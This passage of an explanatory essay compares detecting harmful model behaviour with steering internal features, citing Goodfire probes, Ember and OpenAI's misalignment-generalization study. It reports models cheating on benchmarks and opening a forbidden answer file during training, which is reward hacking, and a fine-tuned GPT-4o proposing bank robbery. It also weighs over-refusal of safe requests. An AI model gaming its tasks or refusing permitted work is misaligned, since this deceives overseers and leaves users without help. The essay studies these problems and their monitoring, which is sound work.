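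Goodfire's October 2026 monitor reportedly detects 93% of cheating cases on the open model Kimi K3, with 5.5% false alarms. It probably grew out of the September research, which also covered Kimi K3, and that would make it an activation probe rather than an SAE detector. Those error rates are more acceptable for detecting cheating than for content moderation. Goodfire found cheating in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and at 50% about 94% of the monitor's flags would be correct. If only 1% of cases were bad, as in the worked example, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

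None of these examples is a deployed moderation system that suppresses or amplifies SAE latents. Companies don't have to publish how their products work, so such a system could exist. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) announced the nearest commercial case, Ember, in December 2024. Goodfire removed harmful features from those customers could adjust, but did not suppress them inside the model. To prevent misuse, it monitored and filtered the text going into and out of the model.

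### The case for detection only

Supporters of detection only can argue that an edit adds little to a good detector. Conditional steering needs a detector, so it misses every harmful request that the detector misses. When the detector is right, a refusal is more reliable than an edit that still lets 9% of harmful requests through. A second classifier can also correct a detector's error before the user notices, whereas an edit made in error may give the user a worse answer. Always-on steering doesn't need a detector, but in the worked case it refuses more than a third of the safe requests that the model would otherwise have answered.

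Detection is also easier to test than intervention. An operator can measure a detector's errors on a labelled sample, but to test an intervention they must check everything the model might be asked to do, and studies so far have covered only a few benchmarks.

An advocate of intervention would reply that refusals also harm users. The detector wrongly flags 9,900 safe requests. Blocking would leave all of them unanswered, while the steered Phi-3 Mini would answer about 5,900, though some answers would be worse than usual. An imperfect answer may still help a novelist with a legitimate question about poisoning more than a refusal would.

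Some harmful replies also follow requests that no prompt check should flag. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ideas for getting money quickly, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank. A check on the finished reply could catch this, but blocking the reply would leave the user with no answer to a harmless question.

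### The case for intervention

The bank example also supports the most ambitious argument for intervention, that many different failures can share one internal cause. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area made it misbehave in many others. OpenAI traced much of this to a "misaligned persona" that an SAE had isolated, and steering the model away from it suppressed the misbehaviour. Without steering, a moderator would need detectors for robbery, fraud, dangerous medical advice and any other harms that emerged. If a fifth of all replies were harmful, blocking them would make the service nearly useless, but steering against the shared cause might keep it usable.

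Steering is also quick to adjust, since an operator can change its strength between replies without retraining the model. Edits don't always cause visible damage, either. In a demonstration on Latent Space, Goodfire staff steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while it was running. They switched on a latent for Gen-Z slang across several layers, and the model could still use its tools.

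Slang is much easier to target than harm, however, and a demonstration doesn't measure accuracy. In Claude 3 Sonnet, even moderate steering had side effects on subjects outside the latents' labels. In OpenAI's experiments, further training on correct information pushed the model back towards helpful behaviour, which offers an alternative to a permanent edit. OpenAI also suggests using the persona's activity as an early warning during training, which is a form of detection. An operator who wants to answer the user rather than refuse can discard a flagged reply and have the same model or a different one write another.

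The argument from a shared cause may therefore be stronger for training than for editing live replies. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026), Booth describes a technique that Goodfire unveiled on 5 November. It uses signals from inside a model to help decide which behaviour to reward during training. In one test, the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using internal signals in the reward sharply reduces this kind of cheating. It has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest current systems, but its researchers expect internal concepts to be easier to read in larger models.
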